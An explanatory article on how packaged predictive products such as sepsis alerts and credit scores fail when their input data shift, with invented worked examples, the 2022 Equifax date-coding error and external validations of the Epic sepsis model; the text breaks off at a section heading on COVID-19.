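# How packaged AI products fail when their input data change, and how to find out before release

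## What a packaged AI product expects of its inputs, and how those inputs change

A packaged AI product is a predictive model that one organisation sells or supplies to another for one specific purpose. Hospitals buy software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Screening programmes buy software that reads mammograms, and lenders buy credit scores. The supplier trains the model on past cases with known outcomes. The user then runs it on new cases and acts on the score. This works as long as the new data resemble the old. If the user's laboratory, scanner or database produces data that differ from the training data, the product may return a score that looks normal but is wrong.

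### A fixed model and divided data

The model inside such a product is usually fixed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a locked model in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. Locking is useful because the model in use a year after release is still the one whose accuracy the supplier measured, but a locked model cannot adjust when its input data change.

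The features are fixed too. A feature is one input to a model, such as a blood test result, a payment record or an image. The input specification lists the features a product expects, with their units, source, format and timing. For laboratory tests, *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a 2026 guide for clinical researchers, calls for the name of the marker, its value, the unit, the time point and the source of the measurement. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, add the measurement procedure, the instrument platform and its calibration status. They add these because a model may lose accuracy on another platform even when the test has the same name and unit.

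Neither the supplier nor the user can easily check that the live data match the training data, because each has only one of the two. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) cites privacy rules and the difficulty of moving very large datasets as reasons why training data are not sent to hospitals with the model. Suppose a hospital's glucose readings average 6, while those in the training data averaged 110. Anyone with both numbers would suspect a difference in units, but the hospital has only its own average and the supplier has only the one from the training data.

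Holding both datasets helps, but a team can still get this wrong. Children's Healthcare of Atlanta tried to deploy a model that predicts bloodstream infections in children with central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. *Performance Degradation between Development and Deployment of a Predictive Model* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.97 on historical records, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On live records it scored below 0.60, and repeated troubleshooting did not fix the problem. The team attributed only part of the drop to "train/serve skew", a mismatch between the training data and the live data. It also blamed overfitting and feature leakage, in which the training data contain information that nobody would have at the moment of prediction.

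### Three kinds of input shift

An input shift is any difference between the inputs on which the supplier built a product and those it receives in use.

In a missing-feature shift, expected features are absent. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where a sensor breaks or wears out and its readings stop. In a hospital, a blood test result can be missing because doctors no longer order the test. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses "clinical presence shift" for changes in practice that alter what staff record, and when, while the patients stay the same. *TabFSBench* uses "feature shift" for both missing features and new ones. New features generally do no harm, because the software drops any input the model was not built to take.

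In a measurement shift, the feature still arrives, but a different machine, method or piece of code produces it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the view of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. One example is an eye test on an illuminated chart, where the recorded sharpness of sight changes as the bulb dims with age, even if patients' eyesight stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that was trained on body mass index measured by clinic staff and then receives figures reported by patients.

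In a population shift, the measurements work as before, but the people or cases differ. Butler and colleagues describe a model trained on hospital admissions and then used in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. A population can also shift over time. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* describes a fraud detector built before the pandemic that performs poorly afterwards because shopping patterns have changed.

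Shifts that happen over time are also called drift. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a gradual drift might unfold over five to ten years and an abrupt one within days or weeks. For example, a bulb dims slowly, while a software update can alter every image from a scanner overnight.

### The same changes in standard notation

Statisticians write X for the features and Y for the outcome the model predicts. P(X) is the distribution of the features, for example how many patients are old and how many have high glucose. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a case with given features. In a covariate shift, P(X) differs between the training data and the live data while P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic that starts to treat older patients has a covariate shift if a 75-year-old there has the same risk as a 75-year-old in the training data. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Managing dataset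 shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a typical concept shift.

Real cases usually mix covariate shift with concept shift. The same credit-scoring paper gives rising wages as its example of covariate shift, because an old model that scores people by income may slowly fail as they earn more. But if a given income now buys less than it did, the chance of repayment at that income has probably changed too, which is concept shift.

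Measurement shift is hard to classify in this notation. Rotalinti and colleagues treat it as covariate drift because the distribution of the recorded values changes. Butler and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why that label can be misleading. A sepsis model works at one hospital but fails at another. Investigators find that the inputs have different distributions, so they try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to the training cases most like those at the new site, but it barely helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. The relation between the recorded vital signs and sepsis has therefore changed along with the distribution, and the remedy is to correct the readings.

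Eastwood and colleagues write the recorded data as X = m_E(L), where L is the true underlying state of the case and m_E is the process that records it in environment E. In a measurement shift, only m_E changes, while L keeps the same relation to the outcome Y. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) can then change even though nothing about the disease has changed.

Missing features need separate notation because they change the list of inputs as well as the values. Cheng and colleagues write C_train for the set of features in training and C_test for the set available in use. A product works as its supplier intended when the two sets are equal. In a missing-feature shift, C_test contains only some of the features in C_train. Most models still need a value for every feature, so the missing values must be filled in. In experiments measuring how much accuracy models lose when features are missing, Cheng and colleagues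 used the training average for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones.

### Measures of accuracy

Most of these products turn their inputs into a score and raise an alert or flag a case when the score reaches a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the usual performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, and the model flagged 578 at a threshold of 10%.

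- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the product flags. ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460 benign tumours, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91, and no threshold enters into the calculation.
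- Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. ADNEX ran low on this test, with 23% more malignant tumours than its predictions added up to.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where 5% of tumours were malignant, its positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 12%. A population shift can therefore lower a product's positive predictive value even when the model and the equipment have no faults.

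The threshold reflects a judgement about harm. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman whose cancer gets the surgery it needs. Doctors accepted that trade-off assuming that a score of 10% means a risk of 10%. If a score of 10% comes to mean a different risk, the trade-off changes without any doctor having decided to change it.

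### Why ranking can survive when the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change that shifts all scores equally does not affect it. In an invented example, ten patients have scores out of 100. The three who are ill score 70, 55 and 40, and the seven who are well score 60, 45, 35, 28, 26, 24 and 22. The ill patient has the higher score in 18 of the 21 possible pairs of one ill and one well patient, so AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. The threshold is 50. A new machine then adds 20 points to every score, or subtracts 20.

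| Invented example | AUROC | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.86 | 3 of 10 | 67% | 86% | 67% |
| Every score 20 higher | 0.86 | 6 of 10 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Every score 20 lower | 0.86 | 1 of 10 | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The number of alerts doubles in one case and falls by two thirds in the other, while AUROC stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The probabilities would then be too low to support extensive surgery, even for women at extremely high risk of cancer, but AUROC would still be 0.91. Rotalinti and colleagues note that, in practice, a model may still rank patients correctly after a covariate shift while the share of them above the treatment threshold changes substantially.

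A supplier can therefore quote an accurate, high AUROC for a site where the alerts have become useless. The share of cases flagged is an easy second figure to watch, because users can count alerts the same day, whereas they can't calculate sensitivity or AUROC until the outcomes are known. Users can also compute a drift statistic, which measures how far current inputs or scores have moved from a reference period.

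An input change can alter how the product ranks cases. If a department has two scanners and only one changes, cases from that scanner move up or down relative to the rest, and AUROC falls as well.

### A worked example: one glucose reading in two units

The following model is invented, and much simpler than a real product. It estimates the risk of some complication from a single feature, blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Like many risk scores it is logistic, which means that it adds up its inputs on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not:

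log-odds = −6 + 0.03 × glucose

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A patient with a reading of 180 mg/dL has log-odds of −6 + 5.4 = −0.6, which is a risk of about 35%. If the clinic acts on any risk above 20%, this patient gets attention.

Many laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) instead. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the conversion factor for glucose as 18, so the same blood sample reads 10 mmol/L. If the laboratory's system sends 10 without its unit, the model computes −6 + 0.3 = −5.7, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.3%. The formula accepts any number, so the clinic gets no error message and sees a patient at very low risk.

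Suppose the whole hospital changes units. Predicted risks for patients between 70 and 400 mg/dL, which used to range from 2% to almost 100%, now range from 0.28% to 0.48%, and nobody reaches the threshold. But dividing every reading by 18 keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If only one of two laboratories changes units, the ranking is wrong too, because a patient at 400 mg/dL whose result comes in the new unit scores lower than a healthy patient at 70 mg/dL whose result comes in the old one.

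This is a measurement shift. P(X) has changed because the typical reading is now about 6 instead of about 110. P(Y|X) has also changed because a recorded 10 used to mean dangerously low glucose and now means high glucose. The relation between the patient's actual glucose and the complication has not changed.

The opposite mistake would be easier to spot. A version of the model built for mmol/L would have a coefficient of 0.54, and readings in mg/dL would give every patient a risk of practically 100%. Staff would complain within the hour, whereas an error that stops alerts can last much longer.

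Mix-ups between units happen in practice. The FDA's 2005 *Class I Recall* notice for LifeScan home glucose meters describes how users could accidentally switch the display between mg/dL and mmol/L while setting the date and time. The company had received 40 reports of adverse events worldwide. Stored data can also be misread. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* describes routine records in which a glucose of "45" meant 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL, and a "0" meant that there was no result. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, from a study of kidney disease, reports up to six different units for creatinine, a common blood test. When a laboratory record had no usable unit, the team inferred one from the spread of the values when it could.

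### Possible responses

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues that users who detect a shift must also identify its type before they can choose the right action. In the glucose example, once someone knows the cause, the best repair is clearly to multiply the number by 18 before it reaches the model. Often, though, nobody knows the cause yet or there is no conversion to apply, which leaves four other responses to choose from.

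The product can refuse the input. A range check that rejects glucose below 20 mg/dL would have stopped the reading of 10. But it would have let through a reading of 25 mmol/L, which is 450 mg/dL and means the patient is in serious danger, and the product would have given a risk of 0.5%. Checking the unit is safer, provided the unit is sent with the value. The user can also switch the product off for a time, which Rotalinti and colleagues consider reasonable after a sudden, large shift in a system that diagnoses or triages patients. In either case the patient gets no score, and staff need some other way to decide.

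The product can fill in a missing value with an estimate. If it discards the 10 and substitutes a training average of 110 mg/dL, it calculates the patient's risk as about 6%. That looks more plausible than 0.3%, but the correct figure is 35%, and the patient still falls below the threshold. Filling in a value does the least harm when the missing feature has little effect on the prediction, and the user should be able to see when the product has done it.

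Recalibration means adjusting the threshold or the score scale to local data without retraining the model. In the hospital that changed all its units, lowering the threshold from 20% to about 0.32% would flag the same patients as before the change. Recalibration is quick and suits shifts that move all scores together. Van Calster and colleagues point out that it cannot repair a damaged ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The new threshold would also work only while the fault lasted. If the laboratory went back to mg/dL, that threshold would flag practically everyone.

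Retraining builds a new model from data that include the changed inputs. It can restore a ranking and is the natural answer to a concept shift, but it needs new cases with known outcomes, which Eastwood and colleagues warn can be extremely expensive to collect. In a packaged product, retraining is normally the supplier's job, and the supplier does not have the live data. For measurement shifts in images, Eastwood and colleagues propose adapting the model at the new site instead. The supplier ships a compact statistical summary of the signals that the network computed from its training images. Software at the site then adjusts the early layers of the network until the signals from local images match that summary. This requires neither known outcomes nor the original images, but it produces a different model from the one the supplier tested. Li and Plebani advise reassessing the claimed performance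 after any retraining, changed threshold or changed input mapping.

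## Equifax, 2022: a date error inside credit scores

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and sell them to lenders. For about three weeks in spring 2022, it sold incorrect credit scores because its software measured the age of those records from the wrong date. As in the glucose example, the model worked as designed, but its input data no longer meant what its builders had assumed.

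### From account records to a score

Lenders send the bureau a record of each account, called a tradeline, that shows its opening date, its balance and whether payments arrived on time. The bureau also logs an inquiry whenever a lender asks for someone's file. Software condenses these records into attributes, which are the features of a credit-scoring model. El Cronista's *You could get $95 to $280 from Equifax’s $100M settlement* (2026) defines an attribute as a single data point in a credit file, such as the number of recent inquiries. Many attributes don't appear in the original records and must be calculated. For example, the software calculates the months since the last missed payment from the date of that payment and today's date.

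A scoring model then turns the attributes into a number. The best-known models come from a separate company, FICO, whose standard scores run from 300 to 850, with higher scores for people less likely to fall behind on payments. Some of these statistical models are simple. A scorecard, for instance, assigns a set number of points for the range each attribute falls in, then adds up the points.

Three organisations may be involved in producing and using a credit score. FICO builds the model, Equifax calculates the attributes and runs the model on them, and the lender acts on the score. Some lenders also buy the attributes and use them in their own models.

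### The code change of 17 March 2022

According to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022. From then on, certain scoring models that relied on date-based attributes used a fixed date instead of the current one. The order gives the example of an attribute for whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, citing an industry source, adds two more examples, the number of inquiries within one month and the age of the oldest tradeline.

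The CFPB found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into its live system. Programmers often use a fixed date in tests so that the same file gives the same answer every time, which may be how the date ended up in the live code.

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with that state. It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, so some wrong scores still went out up to 17 days after the investigation began. Lenders apparently weren't told until some six weeks after the fix. On 27 May, National Mortgage Professional's source said the first notice had gone out about a week earlier.

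In a public statement on 2 August, Equifax (2022) stressed that the information in consumers' credit reports had not changed. The error occurred in the step between the report and the score, so people who followed the company's advice to check their reports regularly would have found every account and payment listed correctly, with no sign of the error.

The CFPB found that Equifax had also sold some of the incorrect attributes themselves, so other companies' models may have produced wrong scores too. In a second statement, on 4 August, Equifax (2022) said it had sent updated data to lenders that create their own scores.

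### An invented scorecard with the wrong date

The following scorecard is invented and much cruder than a FICO model. Everyone starts with 560 points and gains more for each attribute:

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since last missed payment | Under 12: 0; 12 to 23: 20; 24 or more: 45; never missed one: 60 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 5 years: 20; 5 to 9 years: 35; 10 years or more: 50 |
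| Inquiries in the past month | None: 25; one: 15; two or more: 0 |

A woman applies for a loan on 1 April 2022. She last missed a payment on 1 February 2020, opened her oldest account on 1 June 2011, and has one inquiry on file, from March 2022. Suppose the software still uses 1 April 2021 as the current date.

| Attribute | Correct value | Points | Value with the fixed date | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
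| Months since last missed payment | 26 | 45 | 14 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years 10 months | 50 | 9 years 10 months | 35 |
| Inquiries in the past month | 1 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Score, including the first 560 points | | 670 | | 640 |

If the lender's threshold is 660, she does not get the loan. Her missed payment looks a year more recent than it is, and her oldest account looks a year younger. The software also leaves out her recent inquiry, so she regains 10 points.

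A second applicant has never missed a payment, has had an account since 2000, and made three credit applications in March 2022. His correct score is also 670, but the software counts no recent inquiries and gives him 695. A third applicant has the same history but no inquiries, and scores 695 on either date. Scorecards award points by range, so many people can have a wrong attribute and still get the right score.

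The error would be worst for someone who missed a payment after the fixed date, say in November 2021. A well-designed program would stop when it calculated the time since the missed payment as minus seven months. A program that ignored anything later than its own "today" would record no missed payments and award 60 points instead of none. The attribute in the CFPB's example, whether someone has "ever" been 60 days late, could also be wrong if the software ignored everything after the fixed date.

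### Why nobody could see the error in a single file

Every wrong value in the table is ordinary. Many people missed a payment 14 months ago or have had no inquiries in the past month. A range check would accept all three values, and a score of 640 is unremarkable. The file has no blank fields, so a check for missing data would pass it too.

To find the error, someone has to compare the attribute with other data. The woman's credit report gives the date of her missed payment, so a reviewer can count the 26 months since then and check the attribute against that. The error would also show up across many applicants, because a date that is one year behind makes the typical account appear a year younger overnight, which cannot happen in a real population. Checking the final scores would be less effective, because so many of them would not change.

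If the fixed date had been the day of the release, even these comparisons would have shown no error that day. The date would have been correct on the first day, one day off on the second, and three weeks off by the time of the repair.

This is a measurement shift, because the code that produced the features changed while the borrowers and their debts stayed the same. Unlike a hospital-wide change of units, which leaves patients in the same order, the wrong date changed how applicants ranked. The first two should have tied at 670 but scored 55 points apart. Lowering the threshold to 640 would correct the woman's result but not that of the man whose score was too high. The right repair was to restore the current date and recalculate the scores, which did not require FICO to retrain anything.

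### How many people the error affected

The published figures look inconsistent mostly because they count different things. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, were among the first to give a number. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) reported Equifax's estimate that the error may have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. Freddie Mac (2022) gave the same percentage, but of credit reports. In August 2026, Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) put the number of people in a class action over the error at about four million.

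| Source of the figure | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, June 2022 | Scores that the error may have affected | About 12% |
| Equifax, August 2022 | People whose score shifted by 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 |
| CFPB, January 2025 | People scored at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 |
| CFPB, January 2025 | People whose score fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 |
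| Orrick, August 2026 | People with a wrong score or attribute reported to a third party | About 4 million |

Equifax's and the CFPB's figures for large score shifts can both be right. Equifax counted shifts of 25 points or more without giving their direction, while the CFPB, using Equifax's own analysis, counted only decreases. If both counts are drawn from the same group of people, up to 160,000 people the CFPB did not count may have had scores at least 25 points too high.

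The choice of a 25-point cutoff mattered more because it left out over 460,000 people who, according to the CFPB, lost between 10 and 24 points. A loss that size can move someone below a lender's threshold, as it would the borrower in the example above who should have scored 665.

Equifax also emphasised how many scores had not moved. Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, quoted the company as finding no shift in the "vast majority" of scores, though the statement on its website now reads "majority". Either word is compatible with an error in 12% of scores, but the share varied between lenders. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren mentions a big bank that reported that 18% of its applicants had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points.

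The number of people who lost money is much less certain. In its 4 August statement, Equifax wrote that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered less favourable terms. The two claims don't quite conflict, since a lender can approve a loan and still charge more for it. Inman (2022) also asked whether lenders, and then Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, might face greater losses on loans to people whose scores were too high.

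### Repayments, penalties and the class action

Correcting the scores did not change the terms of loans that lenders had already priced. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the rates they should have had. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, "dozens" of them did this and claimed reimbursement. Each lender had to review its own loans, and the Attorney General was still urging more of them to do so two years after the error.

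Equifax settled with Pennsylvania in March 2024 for $485,000. The company estimated that about 51,000 people seeking credit in the state had their scores lowered, excluding "soft" inquiries, which do not affect a score. It settled with New York in January 2025 for $725,000. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that the company estimated about 76,000 New Yorkers had lowered scores, while the state counted over 77,000 by including soft inquiries. Equifax admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement.

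The CFPB's order came three days after New York's announcement and carried a $15 million penalty, only part of which concerns the date error. According to the CFPB's announcement, most of its findings were that Equifax mishandled disputes by ignoring documents consumers sent in and letting deleted mistakes back into their files. The order also covers a separate coding error from March 2022, which duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

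To address the date error, the order requires Equifax to review any system change that it can reasonably expect to have a material effect on consumers' files or the reports based on them, and to monitor the results after release. The Pennsylvania settlement also requires training for developers, including on how to keep test and live systems separate. Banks have their own duties for the models they buy from suppliers such as Equifax.

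The largest sum is the $100 million that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay to settle the class action. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) reports that lawyers for the class call it by far the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Equifax argued early on that a company could reasonably read this duty as not applying to credit scores, according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* (2023). The claim survived the motion to dismiss, and the settlement means no trial will decide the point. Equifax still denies liability. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026) lists the final approval hearing for 22 January 2027.

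The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) uses a 2022 analysis by Equifax to define who can claim. Equifax compared the affected scores and attributes with simulated ones corrected for the error. A supplier can also run this kind of test before release, by replaying records through the old and new code.

### When reporting rules change what a record means

Credit inputs can also change even when all the code works correctly. In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law. When a lender let an up-to-date borrower postpone payments, the law required the lender to keep reporting the account as current. An account that was already late kept that status unless the borrower caught up. The rule applied until August 2023.

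Before the pandemic, "current" normally meant that the borrower had made the payments due. Under the new rule, it could also mean that no payment was due. Both kinds of borrower have zero missed payments in the past year, so a model trained on older records gives them the same points. This is another measurement shift, but Congress made this one deliberately, by law, to protect people who had lost their income. Equifax and FICO had nothing to repair.

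The average FICO score rose from 708 in April 2020, when unemployment was close to 15%, to 716 in April 2021. Postponed payments probably explain only part of the rise. Government support also helped people pay down their credit cards, which is a good reason for a score to go up. An average can't show whether the scores still ranked borrowers correctly.

Student loans offer better evidence on that. The government suspended payments on the loans it held from March 2020 until the autumn of 2023, then kept missed payments off credit reports for another year. Late payments began to reappear on the reports in early 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that more than 2.2 million borrowers' credit scores fell by over 100 points in a single quarter. About 2.4 million of those newly behind had previously scored above 620, enough to qualify for many loans. Their student loans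 had been listed as current for years, whether or not they could have paid. These figures don't directly measure lost accuracy, because some people may have missed payments out of confusion about the restart, which no credit file could have predicted.

Some medical debts, by contrast, disappeared from credit reports. An earlier New York agreement with the three bureaus, described by JD Supra, had set a grace period before medical debt could appear on a report. In 2022 and 2023 the bureaus voluntarily went further, removing paid medical debts, waiting a year before listing unpaid ones, and dropping those under $500. A model that counts unpaid debts still gets a number, but a zero can now mean either no debt or an unpaid hospital bill of $400.

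This removal probably did little harm to the ranking, because medical debt was a weak predictor of repayment. In 2014 the CFPB found that people whose unpaid debts were mainly medical repaid their other debts about as well as people who scored 10 points higher. For those who had paid off their medical debts, the gap was as much as 22 points, so older models had scored both groups too low. That year FICO released a model that ignores paid debts and gives unpaid medical debts less weight, but mortgage lenders kept using older versions for years.

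In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to bar unpaid medical debt from the credit reports that lenders use, and forecast that scores would rise by an average of 20 points for 15 million people. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that July, with the agreement of the CFPB's new leadership. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the agency largely suspended new rulemaking and enforcement on credit reporting during 2025. The remaining limits were the bureaus' voluntary ones and various state laws. The CFPB has since argued that federal law overrides those state laws. Where a state ban holds, an unpaid $2,000 hospital bill stays out of the credit file, but the same bill can lower a score in a neighbouring state without a ban.

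## The Epic sepsis model: one product in many hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have run the Epic sepsis model, each with its own laboratory, patients and record-keeping habits, so its inputs may differ from the training data at any of them from the first day of use. The Equifax error, by contrast, began on a known date with one change to one company's code. Researchers outside Epic have measured the sepsis model's accuracy repeatedly since 2021. Their results range from no better than guessing to very good, and the researchers can trace only part of that variation to the inputs.

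Epic Systems makes electronic health record software. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, put its share of the inpatient market at 41%. The company also supplies predictive models that run inside this software and take their inputs from each patient's chart. It released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

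### Version 1 and its inputs

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented glucose example but with many more features. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure favours small feature weights, which keeps the model from relying heavily on patterns that arose by chance. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, meaning visits or hospital stays. The features cover demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

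The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

### A feature that reflects what doctors already suspect

Antibiotics are among the medication features. Doctors who suspect sepsis usually start antibiotics before they have proof. They also order a blood culture to look for bacteria and a test for lactate, which tends to rise in severe illness. All of these orders go into the record that the model uses. Patients with a new antibiotic order are more likely to have sepsis, so a model trained on past records learns to raise the score when an order appears, even though a doctor has already acted by then.

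In an invented example, a patient has log-odds of −4 (a 1.8% risk), and an antibiotic order adds 1.5, which raises the risk to 7.6%. If the alert threshold is 6%, the alert appears just after the doctor has ordered the treatment it was meant to prompt. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the alert still counts as a correct prediction.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. They calculated accuracy three times, leaving out more of the late scores each time.

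| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first of these orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 figure has little clinical meaning because it was calculated partly from scores for patients who already had sepsis. The scores that could have given doctors new information ranked patients no better than chance.

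The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because the record contains less data of every kind early in a stay, not only because the model depends on antibiotics and other orders. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on file when the first sign of treatment appeared, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data lowered both models' AUROC by the same amount, it explains 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the model's dependence on orders explains the remaining 0.06 or so.

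That dependence matters for input shift because ordering habits vary between hospitals. An antibiotic order is weaker evidence of infection where doctors routinely give antibiotics before surgery than where they reserve them for suspected infections. This difference is a measurement shift. Kamran and colleagues studied a single hospital, so they could not measure how much such differences reduce the model's accuracy.

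Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published benefits for patients. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after staff began to receive the alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study highly prone to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

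### Version 1 outside the company

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, from tests at three sites. The first large outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan. At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It caught 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

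Epic responded that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. But the model would then miss more cases, and its AUROC would still be 0.63.

The two sides had also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when it began. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 may therefore come from the different definitions, but the 2021 study cannot show how much.

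Comparing hospitals within one network removes some of these differences. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested version 1 in nine such hospitals. They later gave Patel and colleagues the results for each hospital, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest, 0.54 and 0.56, came from hospitals where about 12% of admissions involved sepsis. The two hospitals that reached 0.72 had sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%.

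University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One explanation is that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. That would be a population shift rather than a fault in the data feed. But the pattern has exceptions. One hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% scored 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% scored only 0.60, so something else must matter too.

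Results also depend on how long researchers wait for sepsis to appear after an alert. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Sensitivity was 15% and positive predictive value 8% when they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, compared with 41% and 31% when they counted sepsis at any time during the hospital stay. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

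Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their patients, 59% of whom were Hispanic and 26% Black, differed too much from those in Epic's training data. That is possible, but they did not report the model's accuracy for each group, so the explanation is untested.

### What happened to the alerts when COVID-19 arrived

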